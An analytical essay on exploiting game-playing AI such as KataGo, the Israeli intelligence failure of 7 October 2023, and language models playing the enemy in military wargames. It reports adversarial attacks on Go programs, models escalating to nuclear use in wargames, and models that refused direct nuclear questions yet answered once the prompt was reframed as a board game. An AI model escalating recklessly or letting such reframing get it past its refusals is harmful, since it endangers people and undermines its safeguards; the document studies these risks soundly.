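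Nobody can calculate a program's exploitability in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, but an attacker's win rate gives a minimum. If the players take each colour equally often, the game is symmetrical and perfect play guarantees each side half the points. An attacker that wins 97 per cent of games against KataGo therefore shows that its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. The true figure could be higher, because a better attacker might exist. A failed attack proves very little, since each of the nine defenders held off the attackers it had already faced without this showing that it could hold off new ones.

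Now suppose the enemy lands from the sea, which the model omits, and a split force loses 12. Suppose also that the staff could have kept a central reserve, which loses 5 wherever the enemy attacks.

| | North | South | Sea | Worst case in the model | True worst case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Guard the north | 0 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Split the force | 2 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Central reserve | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

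With the landing included, the minimax value is 5 and the split force has an exploitability of 12 − 5 = 7. The tool would have calculated an exploitability of zero in the two-route model. The reserve would have looked inferior in that model, since it loses 5 against each known attack while splitting loses only 2, and a tool that discards inferior plans would have removed it before any commander saw it. A minimax guarantee holds against every enemy strategy in the model, but it does not cover moves that the model leaves out.

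KataGo's search could have considered the ring, which consists entirely of legal moves, but its training didn't cover them. Better training can in principle fix that. No amount of training on the two-route model would produce a sea landing, because the model doesn't include the sea and someone would have to add it.

### Training against a population

Both Go papers suggest that training against a varied population of opponents might make programs harder to exploit. DeepMind developed one such method, league training, for StarCraft II, the game that COA-GPT's researchers also used. The league keeps old versions of its players and adds specialists. Its main agents train to beat every player in the league, "main exploiters" look only for weaknesses in the current main agents, and "league exploiters" look for weaknesses shared by the whole population. An exploiter does not need to be a good all-round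 player, so a league could in principle produce something like the ring attacker and then train against it.

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, do this more systematically. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, set out the cycle:

1. Play the strategies in a small starting population against each other and record the results in a table.
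2. Calculate a good mixture of strategies for each side from that table.
3. Train a new strategy to do as well as possible against the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new strategy to the population and start again.

In rock, paper, scissors, the population might begin with only rock. Training against rock produces paper, which beats it every round. In a table with only those two strategies, paper never loses, so standard PSRO would play it every time and lose every round to an opponent who plays scissors. A safer mixture of the same two strategies plays rock one third of the time and paper two thirds, and it loses at most a third of a point per round on average, whatever the opponent does. The next cycle adds scissors, and the population can then play the unbeatable mixture.

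Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call the loss from the safest available mixture "population exploitability". In this example it falls from 1 to ⅓ and then to 0. They prove that for any version of PSRO that chooses its mixtures using only results from within the current population, there are games in which it never reaches an unexploitable mixture, or reaches one only after adding every strategy in the game. Adding every strategy is easy when there are three, but infeasible with the number available in Go or war.

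Their remedy is to train several candidate strategies in each round and add the one that leaves the whole population least exploitable. They tested it on small games, the largest of which was a bidding game with 13 cards. After about 154 million steps of play, standard PSRO had an estimated population exploitability of 0.193 and the new method 0.046, where zero would mean that no opponent could gain an advantage. This is a large improvement, but some exploitability remains even in a card game, and the trained opponents used to estimate it may have missed weaknesses.

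Results from Street Fighter, a faster and messier game, are less encouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis, Ding (2026) took the best player from each training method, froze it and trained a new attacker against it. The attackers won 94 per cent of games against league-trained players. Against players trained with PSRO, they won 97 per cent when those players were on the left of the screen and 88 per cent when they were on the right. A player trained only against the game's built-in opponent lost 99 per cent, so league training and PSRO lowered the loss rate by only 2 to 11 percentage points. People could also beat the trained players fairly consistently by guarding and using well-timed low kicks.

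These players were much weaker than KataGo by the standards of their game, and the built-in opponent beat most of them. Longer training might have closed more of the gap. But league training had already used about 14 times as many steps as simple self-play, and the computation required is a serious obstacle to using these methods for military simulations, which can be slow to run. PSRO has to train a new strategy separately for every player in every cycle. Bighashdel and colleagues reduced this computation by training all players on one shared batch of recorded play. But the batch comes from the existing strategies, so it may contain little about the situations that a very different strategy would create. The researchers had to add deliberate exploration to reduce the resulting distribution shift.

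Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, searched directly for weaknesses in a leading program that plays simulated football. His method divided the pitch into 160 areas by the ball's position and, for each area, repeatedly altered the starting situation to find cases where the program did much worse than another program would have. It found failures across the pitch, including trouble with offside positions. A map of weak points like this would probably be more useful than a single successful attack to staff deciding when to trust a tool. The failures also suggest that the problem is not limited to Go.

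### How far the comparison with war holds

In some ways the Go experiments exaggerate the danger. The attackers could query the defender's network on any position, and they played against a frozen copy until they found an attack that worked. An enemy in the field might face a particular planning tool only a few dozen times, and it sees only what troops do after a commander has accepted, changed or ignored the advice. If an attack succeeds, the enemy may not know whether the software, the commander or the weather was responsible. The software may also have changed by the next attempt.

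An enemy with a stolen copy would be in a position much closer to that of the attackers in Go. One that could buy or build a similar system might also do fairly well, though in Go the ring attacker, without retraining, won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs that learned by self-play. That supports the advice to use several different models, since an attack tuned to one transferred poorly to the others. But the human expert, who understood the idea behind the attack, also beat Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits. Using different models seems to protect better against an attack tuned to one of them than against an enemy who understands the weakness they share.

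Defenders in war also have fewer examples to learn from. KataGo's developer could repair the program against a known attack because he had records of it and could generate as many more examples as he liked. A military staff that has just suffered a new kind of attack has only one example, which may be unclear.

War also lacks the fixed rules and agreed definition of winning that made Go a favourable case for AI. An enemy can make moves that no rulebook lists, such as bringing a new weapon, hiding its forces, recruiting an ally or attacking the supply of spare parts. It can also be unclear what each side counts as winning, because a government may accept heavy losses to stay in power or to draw another state into the war.

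The two sides in a war may also share interests, such as avoiding a nuclear exchange or keeping a ceasefire. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, point out that self-play works differently when players share an interest. A hostile copy benefits from exposing its partner's mistakes, but a cooperative one avoids them because they would hurt both. The trained player therefore does well with its own copy but badly with unfamiliar players. For example, two copies of a planning tool might settle on withdrawing aircraft as a signal of restraint, while a real enemy might read the same withdrawal as preparation for a strike.

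The person who makes the decision gives a decision-support system a protection that KataGo lacked. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness. A system fails it if a person of ordinary skill could take over at certain moments and consistently get a much better result. All the defended Go programs fail, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could stop these attacks virtually every time. This is partly good news for military tools, since a competent officer might see at a glance what the software has missed.

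However, the standard assumes that an all-knowing observer tells the person when to step in. An officer would have no such observer, and the screen would still show a 99 per cent chance of winning one move before the ring of stones was captured.

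## 7 October 2023: warnings judged implausible

Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Several Israeli soldiers had worked out beforehand what Hamas was preparing, but their superiors overruled them. The systems in the Air Force test and the Go experiments failed in situations that their training had omitted or barely covered. Israeli intelligence, however, had held a written plan of the attack for more than a year, so the case is a good test of the idea that surprise comes from missing data.

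### What Israeli intelligence had

Israeli military intelligence obtained an outline of Hamas's plan in 2018 and a detailed version in 2022 (in March according to The Jerusalem Post, in May according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*). Officers code-named the 40-page document Jericho Wall. It called for an attack on a Jewish holiday or a sabbath, according to Hanauer and Connell's *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024), a study for a US defence research institute. Drones would knock out cameras and communications, and fighters would then storm army bases and villages. The real attack came on a Saturday that was also a holiday, and it followed the document almost exactly.

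Senior commanders heard in a July 2022 briefing that this plan was the gravest threat they faced on the border, but they thought Hamas could not carry it out. According to testimony reported by Ynet, most senior officers who discussed the plan took it to show what forces Hamas hoped to build, rather than what it was about to do. The army's operations staff discussed it twice that year and took no new measures, because no new intelligence had arrived. Some officers who read it in the year before the war did not know that its core dated from 2018, so they did not realize that Hamas had been working on it for five years.

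In July 2023, a non-commissioned officer known as V., in the signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, reported that elite Hamas battalions were practising twice a week to seize villages across the border. In a dossier on the training issued on 19 September, the unit warned that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages, according to Harding (2024) in *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again*. V. then emailed several officers to say that Hamas had trained forces ready to carry out Jericho Wall on command. Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, the intelligence officer of the division guarding the Gaza border, replied that the scenario was "completely imaginary", according to Fabian in *Lt. Col. Aryeh Amidror named as Gaza Division intel officer*.

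The Jerusalem Post gives several reasons why V.'s superiors discounted her. She had been warning of an invasion since 2022 and none had come, and she never gave a date. She had also done the research on her own initiative, in a unit that was supposed to collect intelligence and leave its interpretation to a separate division. Of these reasons, only the lack of an invasion so far bears on whether she was right, and it is weak evidence against her because she had not predicted a date.

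Soldiers monitoring the border cameras, most of them women, reported for at least three months that Hamas was training several times a day, digging holes and placing explosives along the fence. Amidror reportedly treated these signs as unimportant too. A source in Gaza for Shin Bet, the domestic security service, warned of an attack in the week after Yom Kippur, in late September. His handlers' managers thought him credible but did not pass the report up because they expected more intelligence to arrive if an attack were near, and Unit 8200 had received more.

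In the last hours before the attack, dozens of Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards. Shin Bet agents dismissed this because a similar number had done so a year earlier, according to Michigan Public (2025). That may have been a poor comparison, since The Jerusalem Post lists October 2022 among three occasions when Hamas nearly invaded, and the earlier activation may have been part of the preparations for that invasion. Army and Shin Bet chiefs conferred during the night and decided that Hamas was probably holding an exercise. They sent a small team south in case of an infiltration but otherwise left the forces on the border as they were.

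### Four weak signs, separately and together

Hanan Gefen, a former commander of Unit 8200, thinks the main failure that night was that nobody put the reports together. He told Lappin, in *'There was no focal point on Oct. 7'*, that information came in separately from Shin Bet, the border cameras and other units, and that no office was responsible for assessing it as a whole.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose analysts put the chance of a mass attack in a given week at 1 in 10,000. Four signs then appear, each ten times as likely before an attack as in an ordinary week. Each sign multiplies the odds of an attack by ten, so an office that sees only one raises its estimate to about 0.1 per cent and reasonably does nothing, while an office that sees all four raises it to about 50 per cent.

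This multiplication assumes that the signs are independent, meaning that in an ordinary week, one sign doesn't make the others more likely. But Hamas held many exercises, and a large one would produce drills, drone flights and newly activated phones at once. The four signs together may therefore have been little stronger as evidence than any one of them. The Israelis treated preparations for war as an exercise, unlike RYAN's officers, who had considered that an exercise might be cover for war.

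The starting estimate matters just as much. If the analysts had begun at one in a million, the same four signs would have raised their estimate to only about 1 per cent. The Israeli commanders seem to have started with a very low estimate, although there is no evidence that they wrote down a figure.

### What the automated systems did

Most of Israel's extensive automated equipment on this border could detect people near the fence but not a decision to go to war. Hanauer and Connell describe some of these systems. *7 October* (Bar, 2024), an essay by a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, describes others, including two older warning methods that had lapsed.

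| Tool | What it was for | Condition by 7 October |
|---|---|---|
| Fence sensors and cameras | Detecting movement and breaches | Hamas destroyed them or cut their power as the attack began |
| Observation balloons | Watching the border area | Three had failed, with repairs postponed until after the holiday |
| Monitoring of field radios | Noticing changes in the volume and pattern of calls | Unit 8200 had stopped intercepting Hamas's handheld radios |
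| List of war indicators | Estimating the probability of war from enemy preparations, whatever the enemy seemed to want | Largely disused |

Even if the fence sensors had survived, they would have given only a few minutes' warning. The last two methods look more useful. Bar thinks radio monitoring would probably have given clear early warning, and the attackers did carry handheld radios. But most Hamas fighters learned of the attack only a couple of hours beforehand, so a sudden change in radio traffic might have come very late.

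Rimer writes in *October 7 failure* that alert systems in Unit 8200 were also offline in the hours before the attack and that another critical system was shut down for the holiday. This would be important if true, but Rimer gives no source in this opinion article and does not explain what the systems were meant to detect.

Early commentators often blamed reliance on AI. Bar, writing in June 2024, before the army released its findings, criticised a "love affair" with AI and cyber intelligence. His most specific complaint is that staff stopped sending relevant reports to the people who needed them. As the volume grew, the services put everything into a shared pool and left analysts to search it. An analyst who was sure that Hamas did not want war had little reason to search for invasion plans, and Bar says the right people never retrieved Jericho Wall. That may explain why some officers had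 not heard of it, but it can't be the main explanation, because senior commanders had received briefings on it in 2022.

Later inquiries support a narrower criticism. Military intelligence concluded that it had too many officers who knew technology and too few who understood how a group like Hamas thinks. Major General Roni Numa, who leads the army's review of how it handled Jericho Wall, said in 2026 that serious people in some units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* quotes him as "very shocked" by this. But he was describing a bad staffing idea and gave no example of the software missing a warning.

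AI may have done more harm through the confidence it gave commanders. After 11 days of fighting in May 2021, the chief of staff and the prime minister concluded that Israel's new AI-based way of war had shown Hamas how badly it could suffer. The army believed it had destroyed 100 kilometres of tunnels, but The Jerusalem Post reports that it had destroyed 25 kilometres out of about 500. On the public evidence, officers themselves judged a mass attack unlikely, rather than taking that estimate from a program.

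### The belief that Hamas was deterred

The most common explanation is that Israeli leaders shared a false belief about Hamas. Broken into steps, the reasoning was roughly this:

1. Hamas wants to govern Gaza and benefits from calm.
2. It knows that a large war would cost it far more than it could gain.
3. It could not get a large force across the border anyway.
4. So its plans and drills are for show, or for some distant future.

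Some evidence supported the first step. Hamas stayed out of the fighting when Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, fought Israel in August 2022 and May 2023. Israeli leaders took this as restraint, but a group saving its strength for a larger attack would have done the same.

The second step was also reasonable. Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who drew up the plan, opposed using it because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and cause Hamas to collapse, according to Ynet. Hamas's leaders removed him from his post. An Israeli analyst who reasoned that a sensible Hamas commander would not launch the attack was right about Saad, but wrong to assume that Hamas's leaders would weigh the costs the same way.

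The third step helped to protect the other two from contrary evidence until the morning of the attack, when it failed within minutes. Harding writes that senior officers took the training as a sign of what Hamas wanted to do but not of what it could do. Others took the plan as a sign that Hamas's forces were growing but not that it intended to use them. An officer who held both views could dismiss evidence of intention because Hamas seemed too weak to attack, and evidence of strength because it seemed unwilling to. Zitun reports in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* that the army's inquiry criticised the intelligence directorate for seeking explanations that fitted the accepted view, and that its analysts had argued for keeping capabilities and intentions separate.

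Some evidence suggests that the belief was not universal. In March 2023 military intelligence took the unprecedented step of updating its annual assessment to warn that war had become more likely. But according to Bar, these warnings concerned an attack on several fronts, coordinated by Iran, so they gave nobody a particular reason to reinforce the Gaza border.

### Four other explanations

Israel had also cut back its intelligence gathering in Gaza. Military intelligence stopped running human sources there after a 2012 ruling gave that work to Shin Bet alone. In 2021 Unit 8200 reduced its Gaza staff and stopped collecting overnight and at weekends, and the army closed its unit for monitoring Arabic social media. These cuts probably reduced the chance of learning the date, which Hamas told only a few people. They also made it harder to discover the three near-invasions of 2022 and 2023, which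 Israel learned about only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners. Some important data were therefore missing, but a human source had warned of an attack, and the army's own expert panel concluded that the surprise did not come from "a lack of information—quite the opposite" (Lappin, 2025, *‘Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness’*). Even without a date, the existing information was enough to justify more troops on the border.

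There were so few soldiers at the border because the army trusted the fence. The barrier had cost more than a billion dollars, and small attempts to cross the border in May 2021 had failed. The army had in effect tested the barrier only against small raids, but relied on it to stop larger attacks too. Its inquiry found that it had relied too heavily on "intelligence, barriers, and defensive measures alone" (quoted in Dawn, 2025). The army could not reasonably plead ignorance, because it had Jericho Wall, a Hamas attack plan that described how the attackers would blind the cameras first.

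Hamas also deceived Israel. According to the army's summary, quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), Hamas systematically reinforced the impression that it did not want a large war. Protests along the fence in September 2023 served as cover for placing explosives. But some of what looks like deception in hindsight may not have been. Hamas stayed out of fighting in 2019 but fought in May 2021, which would have weakened any reputation for restraint. It also hid surprisingly little. It posted videos of fighters storming mock Israeli villages, and V. understood the drills despite the deception. The deception seems to have worked mainly on people who already believed that Hamas did not want a large war.

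The last explanation is that the army had set its alert levels for small raids. In the extreme scenario used by Southern Command, which was responsible for the Gaza front, several dozen attackers crossed at six to eight points without warning. According to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, about 5,500 people crossed through 114 breaches on the day, more than 14 times the number of breaches in that scenario. Planning for small raids may also help explain the response to the SIM cards. A few dozen active phones matched a raid by a few dozen men, and a small team was a sensible response to a raid of that size.

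The shared belief seems to be the most important of these causes, because it helps to explain the others. Officers who had taken a mass attack seriously would have had reason to keep listening to the radios, doubt the fence and plan for more than eight crossing points. But this explanation is also convenient for the organisation, because it treats the mistake as one that everybody shared. Hanauer and Connell put more weight on particular leaders' decisions, including keeping 35 battalions in the West Bank and only 3 on the Gaza border. The review of Jericho Wall covers officers but not politicians, and its findings were still unpublished in October 2026, according to Srugim's *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה*. That month the army declared its inquiries complete and gave V. a certificate of appreciation.

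### The conception of 1973, and whether anyone can prevent this

Israel had made a similar mistake 50 years earlier. Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, after Israeli military intelligence had insisted that they would not. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed a theory that Israelis still call the "conception", which held that Egypt would not try to retake the Sinai Peninsula until it had enough air power, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The reasoning about air power may have been sound, but it assumed that Egypt wanted to retake the whole peninsula. According to Bar, Egypt wanted only to cross the Suez Canal, hold its banks and wait for a ceasefire, and Israel had information to that effect.

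In 1973 analysts at least assessed the danger every day and called it a "low probability". Bar claims that in 2023 the probability of a mass attack was not even discussed. His claim seems too strong, given the meetings about Jericho Wall, but the participants in those meetings treated an attack as a distant possibility.

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the classic study of surprise attack, separates signals, which point to what the enemy is going to do, from noise, which is evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. Signals are easy to pick out afterwards, when everyone knows what to look for. This fits the SIM cards well but Jericho Wall less well. A detailed plan that the enemy is rehearsing is a strong signal, and V. had already separated it from the noise, but her superiors did not believe it.

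Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that reforms cannot eliminate intelligence failures, because every remedy has drawbacks. A more sensitive warning system gives more false alarms, and people stop listening. In April 2023 Israeli intelligence warned of possible danger from Gaza. No attack came, and officers concluded that they had wasted resources on a false alarm, which later made them less willing to take the threat of an invasion seriously. Betts was also sceptical about appointing people to argue against the accepted view, since others can come to treat their objections as routine and ignore them. Israel had created a unit for this after the 1973 war, but by 2023 it had shrunk almost to irrelevance. A few weeks before the attack, the army set up additional "red teams" to question whether Hamas was deterred, and at the end of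 September they reported that it largely was.

Betts's argument is persuasive about surprise in general, but it does not show that this failure was unavoidable. V. suggested preparing plans to limit the damage if the attack came; she did not ask her superiors to predict a date or start a war. Putting a few more companies on the border over the holiday would have been a burden, but a far smaller one than an invasion, and her superiors could have done it without agreeing that an invasion was likely.

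### What a model would learn from the archive

If the army had trained a model before the attack to sort incoming reports by importance, using analysts' past decisions as labels, V.'s reports would have carried labels such as "exercise" or "unlikely". The model would have learned to rank similar reports low, even with Jericho Wall in its training data. It would also have scored as accurate when tested on other reports graded by the same analysts. Planners' assumptions can enter planning software through labels like these.

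The archive might also omit the reports that analysts trusted least. After the 1973 war, a former head of Unit 8200 searched for intelligence that had contradicted the conception. He told Bar that analysts had never filed most of it because they judged it unreliable. A model trained on those files would have rated the conception as very well supported.

Labelling reports by what happened next, instead of by what analysts thought, would not have solved the problem, because correct labels became available only after the war had begun. Before 7 October 2023, no Hamas drill had led to a mass invasion. The alert of April 2023 would have counted as a false alarm, although Israel now believes that Hamas almost attacked that month.

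V. relied much less on the record of past outcomes, because she compared Hamas's drills with the steps its plan required. Software could help with this comparison, and might make it faster for hundreds of captured plans. In July 2023 it could have reported that Hamas was rehearsing Jericho Wall, but the report would have gone to the same officers who had already decided the plan was unrealistic.

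## Language models as the enemy in wargames

Armies use red teams partly to propose attacks that their own planners would dismiss. But good red teams are expensive, and their members may share the planners' beliefs, as Israel's did before the Hamas attack. Researchers and some armed forces have therefore tried using a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, to play the enemy. It can play hundreds of games in a few hours, and its training text covers far more military history than any officer has read. However, it may mostly play the enemy that this text describes, giving officers more practice against what they already expect.

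### From a prompt to an enemy commander

Organisers seldom train a model specially to play the enemy. Instead, they give an existing model a prompt, which is text that sets out its role, the situation, its objectives and the form of its reply. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a prompt used in November 2025, when the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia in an Arctic crisis against 15 defence attachés and other officers from NATO countries. The prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions, the largest to Putin's regime. Rules adjusted these weights during play, for example by adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight if NATO used force. The prompt also penalised escalation according to the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest in Russia.

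A language model playing the enemy can choose its moves from a menu or write them as free text. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used a menu of 30 moves, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital, and a formula to calculate the result of each turn. Free text allows moves the organisers never thought of, but a person or model then has to judge what happens. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) presents Snow Globe, a system in which people or language models can do each job in a written wargame, from preparing the scenario to analysing the result.

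When a language model playing the enemy chooses its moves from a menu, it cannot make a move that the menu's author did not list. If it writes its moves as free text, it can propose a surprising plan, but the plan succeeds only if the game's judge rates it as credible. A judge that is a copy of the same model provides little independent check, because it has learned the same ideas about what works in war.

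Some models also refuse to play the enemy. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, would not answer direct questions about launching nuclear weapons, but all nine models in the study took part when the prompt presented the same decision as a move in a board game.

### Current military use

In official wargames, AI has mostly helped the people running the game rather than playing the enemy. The US Air Force first used its WarMatrix platform operationally in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. Jamison (2026) reports in *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* that more than 150 people took part, and that the platform linked data with simulation models, recorded decisions and used AI to speed up analysis.

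In the 2026 academic year, a few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to judge moves faster, as its journal War Room (2026) reports. The US Naval War College tried AI tools for analysis during Global 21, a game with more than 700 participants. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, warn that such tools can struggle to tell which player decisions matter. The Snow Globe system comes closer to supplying an enemy, since *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, lists simulated allies and adversaries among its uses.

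An AI plays the enemy in the US Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament, but it is apparently not a language model. According to the announcement quoted in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026), the AI comes from the company Strategy Robot and uses computational game theory to produce and adapt its plans. A language model helps players review their games afterwards. The tournament runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so its final results are months away.

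The rules of the Marine Corps' "Fight Club" should make it a useful test. Players face the AI in two scenarios, a battle between carrier groups and a drone swarm, and can play many times. MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* explains that the final score averages each player's five best games in each scenario. A player can therefore lose 20 games while looking for a weakness, much as the attackers did in Go, without lowering their final score. If the best scores come from one odd trick, the Marine Corps will have found a weakness in its AI that an average win rate would hide.

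### How readily the models escalate

Most wargame experiments with language models have measured how aggressive the models are. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, control eight invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases an arms race ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The Decoder reports that Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers, said the AI was "always playing Curtis LeMay", an American Cold War general known for his aggressive stance on nuclear weapons.

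Fewer studies compare language models with people. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 107 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams of players in the same crisis. The experts' and models' answers overlapped considerably. But Payne notes that the models were more aggressive than the experts, were strongly affected by how the scenario was framed, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The last limitation is serious for a red force, which has to play a specific enemy.

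In Payne's own tournament, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, the best-known figure from such wargames, and threats of a strategic strike in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because the game sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

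The 95 per cent figure may overstate nuclear use because it counts every move rated 450 or higher on the hidden scale. Two of those moves are threats, one targeting major cities and the other preparing a final strike. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat when no one had used a nuclear weapon. If those cases came from three separate games without a nuclear strike, the figure would fall from 20 games in 21 to 17, or 81 per cent, which is still very high.

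The rules also rewarded escalation. Territory moved towards the side that chose the more extreme action, in proportion to how much more extreme it was, and a lead of five points won the game. A concession therefore lost ground unless the opponent conceded at least as much. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the conditions for victory did not take deaths into account. Players in one scenario read that "success requires decisive nuclear action".

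Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of games. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios with five options, from no escalation to nuclear use, and gave each version to eight models five times. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and four from Chinese developers. Nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of the answers, depending on the model, but nuclear use was always below 2 per cent.

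Part of the gap arises because the 2 per cent figure is a share of answers and the 95 per cent figure is a share of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or roughly 31 choices between the two players. If each choice independently had a 1.9 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, which was Gemini's rate in the benchmark, about 45 per cent of games would include at least one strike. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules, the deadlines and an opponent who also escalates.

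This makes it hard to tell whether newer models escalate less. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the 450 level in 86 per cent of its games, while the later Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the benchmark. This difference may be due more to the test than to the version. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, reached the 450 level in 64 per cent of its games but rarely chose nuclear use when answering single questions. None of these studies covers the models released in the second half of 2026.

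### A calmer Russia

In Wolfe's Arctic game, the crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. It never made a direct nuclear threat. Attachés recognised its mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable operations from real Russian behaviour.

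The model also caused difficulty for the players by inventing a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform. The allies had to debate how to challenge a claim that sounded plausible but had no legal basis. The model cited a 1974 convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. A real government might make a false legal claim on purpose, so this mistake arguably improved the game. The model also mistakenly offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas, which Poland does not buy, and this did not improve the game.

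Four outside experts on Russia reviewed the game and complained mainly that the enemy was too sensible. It escalated in measured steps, its agencies cooperated without friction, and it never bluffed or took the sudden, disproportionate action that the experts associate with the Kremlin. Wolfe attributes this partly to the training text and partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and did not describe Putin's personality. One game with an old model is weak evidence, but the enemy's caution contrasts with Payne's results, where the rules rewarded escalation and most games included nuclear strikes.

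### Corpus or objectives

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) trace language models' difficulty with de-escalation to their training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a limited nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. They voice their doubts in private meetings, so those doubts never reach the training data. A model trained on this material would therefore learn many more reasons to escalate than ways to stop.

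In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that escalation comes from the game's objectives. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and ran three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers a few times each, using language models they do not name. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

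They admit that so few runs cannot settle the question. If half of all games without a set goal ended in nuclear war, three peaceful runs in a row would still happen one time in eight. Their games also differed from Payne's in two ways, because the players wrote their own moves and chose their own goals.

Payne also suspects that the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, gave GPT-5.2 a habit of restraint that a deadline could override. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 seldom went beyond nuclear posturing and lost all four games it played against other models. When a deadline made defeat final, it reached the 450 level in every game and won six of eight.

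The deadline games partly support League and Dawson, since a deadline that decides the winner is close to an explicit goal. But Claude escalated to about the same high level with or without a deadline. The two models behaved differently under the same rules, which is evidence that something in the models matters too.

In one nuclear-strike board game, only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them always wins. Yet Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The objective was the same in both languages, so the difference probably comes from what the models learned from text in each. Japanese writing on war may be gentler, or the models may reason less well in Japanese and miss the winning move more often.

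### An experiment to separate them

League and Dawson propose keeping the model version and scenario fixed while varying whether the game sets the players' goals and whether players choose moves from a menu or write their own. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. With 100 runs in each of the four combinations, a rise in nuclear use from 30 to 50 per cent would be about three times the standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

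This would show whether goals matter, but it could not rule out the corpus, because the model's training would be the same in every run. A goal might lead to nuclear strikes only because the model has read so much about threats and so little about compromise. Testing that requires a second copy of the model with further training on texts about restraint, ending wars and accepting defeat. The different explanations then predict different rates of nuclear use:

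| Explanation | Original model, no set goal | Original model, set goal | Retrained model, no set goal | Retrained model, set goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal alone causes escalation | Low | High | Low | High |
| The corpus alone causes it | High | High | Low | Low |
| The goal triggers what the corpus taught | Low | High | Low | Low |

The original model behaves identically in the first and third rows, so an experiment needs the retrained copy to distinguish them. A third copy, trained further on the same amount of unrelated text, would show whether extra training of any kind makes a model more passive. The third row looks most likely because Payne's results and the Japanese prompts suggest that both the game and the model matter.

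### Variety without novelty

An aggressive enemy may still be predictable. For officers who want to prepare for the unfamiliar, a model's aggression matters less than whether it produces strategies its makers did not expect, and none of these experiments set out to measure that.

Language models' answers vary between runs. In the benchmark, models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. In 24 per cent of cases, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This variation is a poor measure of originality, because the differing answers can all be ordinary ones, such as a threat and an air strike.

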